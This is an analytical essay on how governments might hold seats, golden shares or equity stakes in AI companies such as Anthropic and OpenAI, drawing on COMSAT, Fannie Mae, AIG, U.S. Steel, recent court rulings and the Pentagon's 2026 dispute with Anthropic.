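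All three had run large organizations, but it was never very clear whom they were supposed to represent. The government also needed them less than their titles suggest. The founding act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-624* (1962), separately required the president to keep the company's activities under continuous review, so he did not depend on his appointees for information.

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders so that they can make more loans. When Congress turned it into a shareholder-owned company, it let the president appoint five of the company's directors, but only for one-year terms. The law later required at least three of the five to come from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, so most of the president's appointees came from industries that gain when Fannie Mae buys more mortgages.

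In 2004 Fannie Mae's regulator exposed serious manipulation of the company's accounts. President George W. Bush stopped filling the five government seats that year, and Congress abolished them in 2008. The seats may also have done some harm by suggesting that the government would support the company. Many investors assumed that the government would rescue Fannie Mae, as it did in 2008, and this assumption let the company borrow cheaply and take more risk. Lenders might make the same assumption about Anthropic if a government director sat on its board.

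The AIG trust is the closest of the four to Anthropic's. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued AIG with an $85 billion loan, and the government was to receive stock with nearly 80% of the votes. The New York Fed did not want to run an insurance company, so in January 2009 it put the stock into a trust. After consulting the Treasury, it appointed Jill Considine, Chester Feldberg and Douglas Foshee as trustees. They could elect AIG's directors but did not manage the company.

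The trust ended in January 2011. The government had sold its last shares by the end of 2012 and reported an overall profit of about $22.7 billion on the rescue. The trustees deserve only a little of the credit, because AIG's recovery also depended on asset sales, rising markets and extensive government support. Members of Congress had questioned the trustees' independence because all three had held positions in the Federal Reserve System.

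But outsiders could check whether the AIG trustees had met their goal, because AIG would either repay the public or fail to, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no goal that definite. The AIG trust was also temporary, so nobody had to design a way to keep choosing trustees for decades.

### Dartmouth College and the power to add seats

A state legislature that wanted seats on an existing board would have to consider *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. In 1816 New Hampshire rewrote the college's charter, which the British crown had granted in 1769. The state raised the number of trustees from 12 to 21, let the governor and his council appoint the new ones, and added overseers who could veto the trustees' most important decisions. The old trustees, who had chosen their own successors, fought the change. In 1819 the Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution barred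 the state from impairing it.

The ruling protects today's boards less than it protected Dartmouth's. Justice Joseph Story wrote in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the right to change a charter when granting it, and states soon did so routinely. Delaware's corporation law contains such a clause, and Anthropic, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation are all Delaware corporations. *Dartmouth* probably wouldn't prevent Delaware from requiring a government-appointed director at each of them. Delaware would have more trouble adding a trustee to the LTBT, because a private agreement created the trust. A company that disliked a new law could try to reincorporate in another state.

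The constitutional clause in *Dartmouth* binds only the states, so Congress could create federal seats at AI companies, although shareholders might argue that this took part of their property without compensation. Congress avoided much of this difficulty at COMSAT by expressly reserving the right to repeal or amend the founding act. It used that right in 1969 to change how shareholders elected directors, but left the president's three seats alone. JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* reproduces both the reservation and the 1969 amendment.

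### When a company becomes part of the state

If a government appoints too many of a company's directors, courts may treat the company as part of the government. In the leading case, the artist Michael Lebron tried to display a work attacking the Coors brewing family's politics on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak, the passenger railroad that controlled the billboard, refused. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restricts the government but not private companies.

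Amtrak pointed out that the law that created it said it was not a government agency. Congress had written much the same about COMSAT, which "will not be an agency or establishment" of the government. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* that such a sentence could not free Amtrak from the Constitution. A later order, D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025), sets out the resulting test. A corporation is part of the government for constitutional purposes when the government:

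- creates it by a special law
- does so to further the government's own objectives
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors

Adding one government director would leave Anthropic or OpenAI far from meeting this test. Neither company was created by a special law, so even a permanent government majority on the board might not be enough. Government control also has to be permanent. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Fannie Mae was still private, even though its regulator had been running it since 2008, because the arrangement was meant to be temporary. A law that gave AI companies new federal charters and let the government appoint most of their directors would carry a much greater risk of meeting the test.

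A private AI company can refuse to let its chatbot write political propaganda, and it can search users' conversations for signs that someone is planning an attack. If the company counted as part of the government, its constitutional duties might lead a court to treat the refusal as censorship and require a warrant for the search. A government majority could therefore weaken some of the safeguards that the directors were there to protect.

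### Whether the president can dismiss them

A government appointee who can lose her seat at any time will probably do what the person who can dismiss her wants. Congress used to guard against this at many agencies by letting the president dismiss their members only for specified reasons. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection for most officials with executive power.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, on the grounds that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Trump accused them of none of these. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), by six votes to three, that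 this limit was unconstitutional. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the majority regarded the 1935 decision as an anomaly that later cases had already narrowed.

The majority reasons in part that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters, and that nobody can properly hold an official to account if the president cannot dismiss her. This is a serious argument, but it leaves a great deal to one person's judgment. If a government appointee were delaying a dangerous model, a president who wanted it released before an election could replace her. Appointees with secure jobs could more credibly promise to resist.

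It is unclear whether *Slaughter* would apply to a government-appointed director of an AI company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by writing binding rules or suing. A director who casts one vote on a company's business does neither. The Court also accepted that some offices created by Congress may have no executive power. So Congress might be able to protect a director who only has a vote from dismissal. If Congress also let her halt a release on the public's behalf, she would be much more like a regulator and would probably lose that protection.

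In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld limits on dismissing the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition." The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should get such an exception. A new AI commission would have no comparable history.

Some limits on removing lower-ranking officials have also survived so far. In November 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the administration had unlawfully tried to fire Michael Abramowitz, director of the government-funded broadcaster Voice of America. TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director* reports that a 2021 law requires an advisory board to approve his removal. Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members, so it could not approve anything. The protection may not last, because the Congressional Research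 Service says *Slaughter* did not settle how far Congress can protect officials below agency heads.

*Slaughter* is about the president's power to remove officials, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own appointees. California, for example, could give a director appointed by its governor a secure term if the state's constitution allowed it.

### Public broadcasting and the Institute of Peace

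Two disputes in 2025 show how vulnerable presidential appointees can be to removal. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) was a private nonprofit that passed federal money to public radio and television stations. The president appointed its directors with the Senate's consent. In April 2025 the Trump administration told three of the five sitting directors that the president had removed them.

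The government argued that the power to appoint directors includes the power to remove them. The corporation and the three directors replied that Congress had created a private corporation whose directors the president had no power to remove, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump*.

On June 8 Judge Randolph Moss refused to block the removals while the case continued, but his reasoning partly supported both sides. CPB (2025) emphasized his finding that Congress had meant to prevent the president from "directing, supervising, or controlling the Corporation." But local nonprofit law generally lets whoever appoints a director remove her unless the organization's rules say otherwise. CPB's rules did not mention removal at the time of the removals, according to Current's *Judge denies CPB's motion for emergency relief in board removal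 case*. CPB had since amended its bylaws to require a two-thirds vote.

News outlets disagreed about who had won. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters wrote that the three directors could keep their seats, while Bloomberg Law's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Fails to Stop Firings* (2025) called them former members. Moss also wrote that the president "is not free to remove directors and then unilaterally to appoint their replacements," because the Senate must confirm them. One sentence in the original bylaws might have prevented most of this argument. A company that accepts a government director should settle who can remove her, and for what reasons, before she takes the seat.

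Keeping the directors would not have saved the corporation. Congress withdrew its funding in July 2025, and it formally dissolved the following January, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In March 2026, Moss ruled that Trump's order against funding the broadcasters NPR and PBS violated the First Amendment, Michigan Public (2026) reported. His opinion in *NPR v. Trump* (2026) described the corporation as "now defunct."

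The other dispute involved the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984 as an independent nonprofit. The president appointed 12 of its 15 board members, but the law limited their removal. The other three seats went automatically to the secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the appointed members without citing any of the reasons the law required.

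The three remaining officials then replaced the institute's president and transferred its headquarters to another federal agency. Members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk, entered the building with help from the FBI and local police, according to ABC News' *Appeals court puts peace institute back in Trump administration hands*. Most of the staff lost their jobs.

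Judge Beryl Howell ruled in May that the takeover was illegal because the institute was not part of the executive branch. The government answered that the institute used "considerable executive power" in its grants and peacebuilding, so the president had to be able to dismiss its board. In June three D.C. Circuit judges found that the government was likely to win and put Howell's ruling on hold. They pointed to the institute's work on ceasefires in the Philippines and its training of foreign leaders, and added that the people had elected the president, not the board members.

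That order was preliminary and came a year before *Slaughter*. The argument about diplomacy is reasonable, because a body that brokers ceasefires under America's name can interfere with a president's foreign policy. But the argument is less convincing as a defense of how the administration used its control. In December 2025 the State Department put Trump's name on the institute's building, which had no obvious benefit for peace or for taxpayers.

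The three officials on the institute's board held a fifth of the seats and ended up as its only members. A limit on the government's share of seats therefore helps only while the other seats are filled. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require agencies to have a minimum number of members in order to act, and an AI company's charter could apply the same rule to its board.

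A president could not take over Anthropic in quite this way, because he would not appoint most of its directors. But he could use one director to pressure the others. During Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military use of Claude, for example, a director the president could dismiss might have told him how long her colleagues were likely to hold out.

### The Sanders bill

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would give the government far more than one board seat. It would require AI companies with annual revenue above $200 million to hand half of their stock to a public fund. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would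 use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people."

The bill would require each company to issue new stock to the fund in every class that exists. Applied to Anthropic's current structure, which is newer than the bill, this would have striking effects:

- **The trust's seats.** Anthropic would have to issue a second Class T share, so the fund and the LTBT would each have half the votes on the directors the trust now elects alone. Neither could elect anyone without the other.
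- **The other seats.** The fund would have half of the founders' 50.1% of the general vote and half of the Class A holders' 49.9%. That adds up to exactly 50%, so nobody could outvote it.

The OpenAI Foundation would similarly have to share the special stock through which it appoints the company's directors. The bill does not mention either group of trustees, but it would end their independent control of the boards. This will appeal to people who think only a public body should have such power, but not to those who trust the trustees more than the next president.

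Sanders's bill addresses the old problem that directors owe their duties to the company. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. But these goals often conflict, so a director could defend almost any vote by citing one of them. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, points out that the commission would have representatives on the boards of all the AI companies in which the fund held shares. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' conduct, but this ban would be hard to enforce when the commission had chosen directors at all of them.

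The rules for commissioners are stricter than any known rules for Anthropic's trustees. Commissioners could not own AI stock, or work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The five-year rule would have prevented Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from moving straight from such a commission to a job at Anthropic. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. An annual report would describe what commissioners had done on company boards, but the bill also bars commissioners from those boards. Read literally, it would leave the report with nothing to describe.

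The bill's limit on removing commissioners is probably unconstitutional after *Slaughter*. It would let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," the same words the Supreme Court struck down eleven days after Sanders released the text. The commission could argue that voting shares is not executive power, but it would be part of the Treasury and would use its votes to carry out policies Congress had chosen. If the limit were struck down, the president could dismiss without cause the people who controlled half the votes at every large American AI company.

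Sanders told Roll Call that the commission's decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now" (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Voters would have more influence over the commission than they have over the trustees. But the Senate majority leader and the House speaker would draw up the lists of candidates, so one party could control the lists, the nominations and the confirmations at once. The cap of four commissioners from any party would help only if the other three were independent of that party in practice.

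Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that senators from both parties disliked the idea. The Democrat John Fetterman said it sounded "communist." But Trump said in June that he planned to discuss federal stakes with AI companies. A government stake doesn't always come with a board seat. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed not to have a director there.

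### The White House accord

The agreement that AI companies actually signed with the government in 2026 created no government seat. On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and adds no new regulation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks each company for four things:

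1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

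No public official appoints anyone under the US AI accord. Each company designates its own committee, and the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing."

Anthropic and OpenAI already had committees of roughly this kind. The outside auditor could be more useful, because it might tell overseers about failures that employees had dismissed as routine. At OpenAI, a report to the Safety and Security Committee would reach trustees who can stop a release. At Anthropic, a report to the board's safety committee would reach directors the trust elected, but the trustees might still have to ask for a copy.

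Without a seat, the government gets the information a director would have only if a company chooses to share it. The accord could have required auditors to send their reports to a federal agency as well as to the board committee. Officials would then have learned about serious failures without choosing a director, and the president would have had nobody on the board to dismiss. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and it could still recommend that requirement in its report, due around the start of February 2027.

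## Golden shares

A golden share is usually a single share, worth almost nothing as an investment, whose holder must consent before the company takes certain actions listed in its charter.

If Anthropic's charter required a golden shareholder's consent to any merger, a merger would have no legal effect without that consent, even if every director and every other shareholder approved it. The restriction would still apply under new owners, because a charter binds the company no matter who holds its ordinary shares. The charter would also have to require the golden shareholder's consent to any change in the restriction. Otherwise the other shareholders could vote to remove the veto and then approve the merger.

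| Device | What the holder can do | What the holder can't do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto over listed acts | Block those acts, even if everyone else wants them | Start anything, or block an act that isn't on the list | Britain's shares in privatized companies |
| Right to appoint directors | Influence everything the board decides | Win a vote without a majority of the board | The president's three seats at COMSAT |
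| Ordinary equity stake | Collect dividends and vote in proportion to its size | Outvote larger shareholders | The US government's stake in Intel |

A single golden share can carry both a veto and the right to appoint directors. The LTBT's Class T share, which lets it elect directors, is a private counterpart.

### British privatizations and the European court

Margaret Thatcher's government sold many state-owned companies in the 1980s and kept golden shares in some of them, mainly to prevent unwelcome takeovers. Ministers were reluctant to use them. Jaguar's golden share barred any investor from owning more than 15% of the carmaker until the end of 1990. When Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, the government gave up the share more than a year early, and Ford paid about £1.6 billion for the company. But the government did use its share in Britoil, an oil company based in Glasgow, to win concessions.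 It threatened to stop BP from taking control, then allowed the takeover in 1988 after BP gave assurances about Britoil's future in Scotland.

In both cases, ministers had a clear legal power to keep the company independent and chose not to use it. A golden share in an AI company would similarly protect the mission only while its holder cared about the mission.

Golden shares later conflicted with the European Union's rules on the free movement of capital, since a veto over large shareholdings can deter foreign investors. In June 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine but upheld Belgium's in two gas companies. Both governments wanted to secure energy supplies, which the court accepted as a good reason. But investors needed French ministers' approval before acquiring large shareholdings, and there were no precise criteria for when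 ministers would refuse. Belgian ministers could object only to particular decisions, such as a sale of pipelines. They had to act within fixed deadlines and give reasons, and the companies could challenge them in court.

A year later the court struck down Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA, which capped any one investor's votes at 15% and let the government block the sale of an airport. Britain argued that these were ordinary rules of private company law, but the court disagreed because the state had created the restrictions and they discouraged investors from other member countries. The rulings don't bind American companies, but Belgium's share is still a good model for a veto that officials can't use as they please.

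### The U.S. Steel share

Golden shares are common in Europe but rare in the United States, and experts told S&P Global that the U.S. government's share in U.S. Steel was unprecedented. The government was able to obtain it because it had the power to block the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. According to The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger With US Steel*, the Biden administration had halted the deal over national security, and U.S. Steel's annual profit fell from $895 million in 2023 to $384 million in 2024. Donald Trump approved the sale in June 2025 after the companies accepted the golden share.

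The share's main rights concern where the company operates. Fortune (2025) relayed a list that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted on social media. Without the president's consent, U.S. Steel can't:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- change its name
- reincorporate overseas
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- close factories

*Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, an analysis by the law firm Weil, adds that the government must consent to large acquisitions of competing businesses and has the right to appoint a director. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, notes that the government can't transfer the share, receives no dividends from it and has no other votes. Lutnick called the share "perpetual," according to a memo by the law firm Cravath.

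Golden shares rarely belong to a person instead of an office. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that Trump holds the veto over U.S. Steel while he is president, and that it then passes to the Commerce and Treasury Departments. Anything the company does without the required consent is "null and void." Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), however, reports that a White House official told CNBC that future presidents could use the veto themselves or name someone to do it. The charter doesn't mention future presidents. The difference may be small in practice, since a president can usually dismiss the heads of both departments.

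The best-known use of the share came within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this. The company reversed its decision before anyone had to settle whether the plan amounted to closing a factory, which was debatable. Uncertainty about what the list covers can therefore help the holder, because a company that has to deal with the president for years may not want to challenge him in court.

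In his *Letter of November 20, 2025* to U.S. Steel, Trump wrote that he held the golden share himself and designated an under secretary of commerce to monitor the company and its compliance with the agreement behind the sale.

### China's 1% stakes

Chinese state investors have bought stakes of about 1% in important subsidiaries of internet companies. In 2021 a state-owned investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. It chose a government official, Wu Shugang. The year before, a fund backed by China's internet regulator had bought a similar stake in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a state fund had also taken one in an Alibaba subsidiary.

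These stakes work mainly by guaranteeing their holder a director. An ordinary shareholder with 1% would have almost no chance of electing one. TikTok, which ByteDance owns, has said that Chinese law required the stake so that ByteDance could get a news license for some of its Chinese apps. It is hard to tell how much influence the director adds, since the state could already censor the companies and withdraw their licenses.

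A comparable seat at an AI company would be more worrying than one at a steelmaker, because chatbots answer questions about politics. A golden share meant to protect safety should therefore give its holder no say over what a model may discuss.

### What a golden share could protect at an AI company

A short list would cover acts that are rare, hard to reverse and easy for a court to recognize.

| Act that needs consent | Why it belongs on the list |
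| --- | --- |
| A merger, a sale of most of the votes, or a transfer of the most capable models | Buyers could take the technology and leave the mission behind |
| A change to the mission in the charter, or conversion to an ordinary company | The directors' duty to consider the public depends on both |
| Abolishing the trustees, or ending or transferring the stock that lets them choose directors | They could lose their power while the stated mission stayed the same |
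| Closing a safety committee or reducing its power to halt a release | Managers could remove the check without touching the trustees |
| Moving the company's incorporation | Another jurisdiction's law might not enforce the other vetoes |

The transfer of models has to be on the list because a company could otherwise sell its models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, without any shares changing hands. Releases, prices, usage policies and the choice of executives should not be on it. A holder who had to approve every release would be running a licensing system without the rules a legislature would normally write for one.

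At OpenAI, the Foundation can already veto a sale or a change of mission, so a public golden share would matter only if the Foundation didn't use its veto. If California's attorney general held the share, he could block changes that he is now only notified of.

The protection for trustees would matter more at Anthropic, where no public official is known to have a right to object if the trust loses its special stock. The veto would also have to cover amendments to the private trust agreement, or a supermajority of shareholders could weaken the trust without changing the charter.

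This protection would also help bad trustees. If the LTBT's members stopped doing their job, shareholders who wanted to abolish the trust would need the government's permission. The list should therefore protect the trust itself but let individual trustees be replaced under the trust's usual rules.

A veto can preserve a company's mission but can't make the company act on it. If an AI company's managers cut safety testing from six weeks to one, and its directors give more weight to revenue each year, the mission in the charter is unchanged and nobody has done anything that requires consent. A golden share like this one also couldn't have filled the empty seat that caused Anthropic's trust to lose its board majority in 2026.

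The U.S. Steel deal has the same limit. A veto can stop an owner from closing a mill but can't make it modernize the mill, so the companies made separate commitments, including $11 billion of new investment, according to Holland & Knight. An AI company would need to make similar promises, such as reporting serious incidents promptly or paying for the trustees' own staff.

The holder can also give its consent in return for action, as Britain did with BP. A government might allow an AI company's merger only if the buyer doubled spending on safety tests. This makes a veto more useful, but it also lets the holder ask for things unrelated to safety.

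### Proposals for government stakes

The proposals that received the most attention in 2026 would give the government equity instead of a veto. In April, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and give every American a share of the returns. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) cites a NOTUS report that Sam Altman first raised the idea of a government stake with Trump in 2025. In June, Trump told reporters that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public.

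By early July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake with the administration. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* values OpenAI's stake at nearly $43 billion and says that creating the fund would probably require an act of Congress. None of the other companies had said whether they would join. Anthropic was reportedly not involved in the talks and had suggested taxing AI companies to pay Americans a "digital dividend," according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*.

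A 5% stake would give the public money but very little control. If a fund owned 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 2.5% of the general vote and no vote on the trust's directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the board, but the stake would matter more if investors tried to remove directors, which takes two-thirds of the votes. If the Foundation still held 26%, the fund had acquired its 5% from other investors, and both opposed removal, it would take about 97% of the remaining votes to remove a director, up from 90% if only the Foundation were opposed.

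Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, supports sharing the returns from AI because companies built it on public data, research and infrastructure. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a limited public stake would also make AI companies more legitimate. He suggests small, non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing power, defense contracts or access to chips. Such stakes are a sensible way to share profits, but people who receive a dividend have not authorized anyone to decide whether a model is safe.

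Critics cited by Thubron object that the government would become both shareholder and regulator. Even a non-voting stake would create this conflict, because delaying a release could cost the public fund money, as it could the OpenAI Foundation. Officials who had promised voters a dividend would have a reason to approve the release. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would make the conflict much worse because its stakes would be far larger. A golden share with no claim on profits avoids this conflict.

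Under its agreement with Intel, the government may buy another 5% of the chipmaker if Intel loses majority control of its manufacturing operations, according to SAN. This right falls between a stake and a veto. An AI company could similarly give a public fund the right to buy cheap shares if the company dropped its mission or abolished its trustees. That would make either change expensive without letting an official forbid it, though a very rich buyer of the company might pay anyway.

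### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government buys AI, regulates it and uses it in war, so its idea of a safe AI company may differ from the public's. Its dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms, and the main public record of it is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

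Anthropic's case was partly technical. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

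The Pentagon saw the restrictions as a private company's claim to control public decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said such matters did not belong to "unelected tech executives." Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

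Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a calmer version of the Pentagon's argument. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but says the military faces too much uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He has a point, because a commander can't wait for a supplier to respond. But the obvious remedy is to choose another supplier, and Hegseth himself said he had many.

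The Pentagon went much further on February 24, 2026, when Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, and possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

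Two courts then reached opposite results under two different laws:

- **California, August 27.** Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.
- **Washington, September 25.** The D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even without a bad motive.

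The judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about how the model was trained before installation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson answered that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

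The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remained in force in November 2026. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. In California, Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation still stood in mid-October (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

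The government also acted as a regulator during the same months. In June it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models because of fears that users could get around the models' safeguards, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. It was also discussing its own use of Anthropic's Mythos model.

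A golden share would have given the administration another way to pressure Anthropic. Suppose that in February 2026 Trump had held one that required his consent for new classes of stock, which Anthropic later needed for its public offering. He could have refused consent until the company accepted "all lawful uses," and he would not have had to call it a security risk or defend that claim in court. A share meant to protect the mission would have helped the government remove two of the limits that Anthropic considered part of it.

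This could happen even if officials acted in good faith. Many sincerely believe that an AI company makes the country safer by giving the military whatever it lawfully wants. That view is respectable, but an official who holds it will use a safety veto very differently from a trustee who worries about losing control of AI.

### Limits on the holder

Belgium's golden share and the Pentagon dispute suggest several ways to make a veto harder to abuse.

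**Narrow triggers.** A few words in a law can decide a case. Anthropic won under a law that required an adversary and lost under one that covered anyone who might manipulate a product. A charter should define a change of control by a number, such as half the votes, and should explain "national security" and "the public interest" if it uses those terms. It should also bar the holder from refusing consent because of the company's speech, customers or usage policies. However, lawyers can design a deal to stay just below a numerical threshold.

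**Deadlines and published reasons.** The holder should have a fixed time to object, perhaps 30 days, after which silence counts as consent. A refusal should take effect only after the holder publishes its reasons, though it could keep details about dangerous abilities confidential if a judge could read them. The Pentagon's main justification for its action against Anthropic was a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that this order of events is typical of a pretext.

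The company and its trustees should both be able to challenge a refusal in court. Judges might defer heavily to a president who cites a war, as the D.C. Circuit did in April when it declined to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict." They would have less reason to defer if, under the charter, they had to decide only whether the act was on the list and whether the holder had given a permitted reason. But a lawsuit can outlast a merger offer, so the court would need to decide within weeks.

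U.S. Steel's golden share is perpetual, while Jaguar's had an expiry date. A share in an AI company could lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it, which would give legislators a regular chance to examine how the holder had used it. But a divided Congress might fail to vote, and the share could lapse just as the technology became most dangerous. A shorter, automatic extension until Congress voted would reduce that risk.

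The choice of holder matters at least as much as these rules. A president who personally held the share would have a veto over the company while also commanding the military and directing most of the agencies that buy and regulate AI. A state attorney general has no military to equip but must consider voters and local employers. The companies will also resist granting such a share unless they need something in return. U.S. Steel and its buyer accepted one because they needed the government's approval for their deal. The two attorneys general had similar leverage over OpenAI in 2025, and might have it again before a public offering.

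## Dividing appointments among several bodies

A company could also let several bodies each choose some of its trustees. Anyone who wanted to control the trustees would then have to win over more than one body. But each added body may appoint a trustee who disagrees with the rest, and under some voting rules a single trustee can block any decision.

### How much protection the division buys

Suppose one body chooses all five trustees, and an outside interest has a 20% chance of capturing that body and getting its own people appointed. The outside interest then has a 20% chance of controlling the trustees.

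Now suppose that five bodies each fill one seat, that each has the same 20% chance of capture, and that the capture of one doesn't change the odds for the others. Control takes three votes.

- Exactly three captured seats: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- All five: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

These add up to about 5.8%, less than a third of the original risk. The chance of at least one captured seat is much higher, about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so the risk depends heavily on the voting rule.

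| Votes needed to act | Chance that captured trustees can force a decision | Chance that they can block one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Whether a high voting threshold makes an AI company safer depends on what happens when the trustees don't act. If all five trustees on a board must approve a model before its release, one captured trustee can only delay it. But if the model is released unless all five vote to stop it, one captured trustee can let a dangerous release through.

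The reduction in risk depends largely on the bodies being independent. If all five are always captured together, the risk of a captured majority returns to 20%. The same is true if only three are always captured together, since three make a majority. If two are always captured together and the other three are independent, the risk is about 10%.

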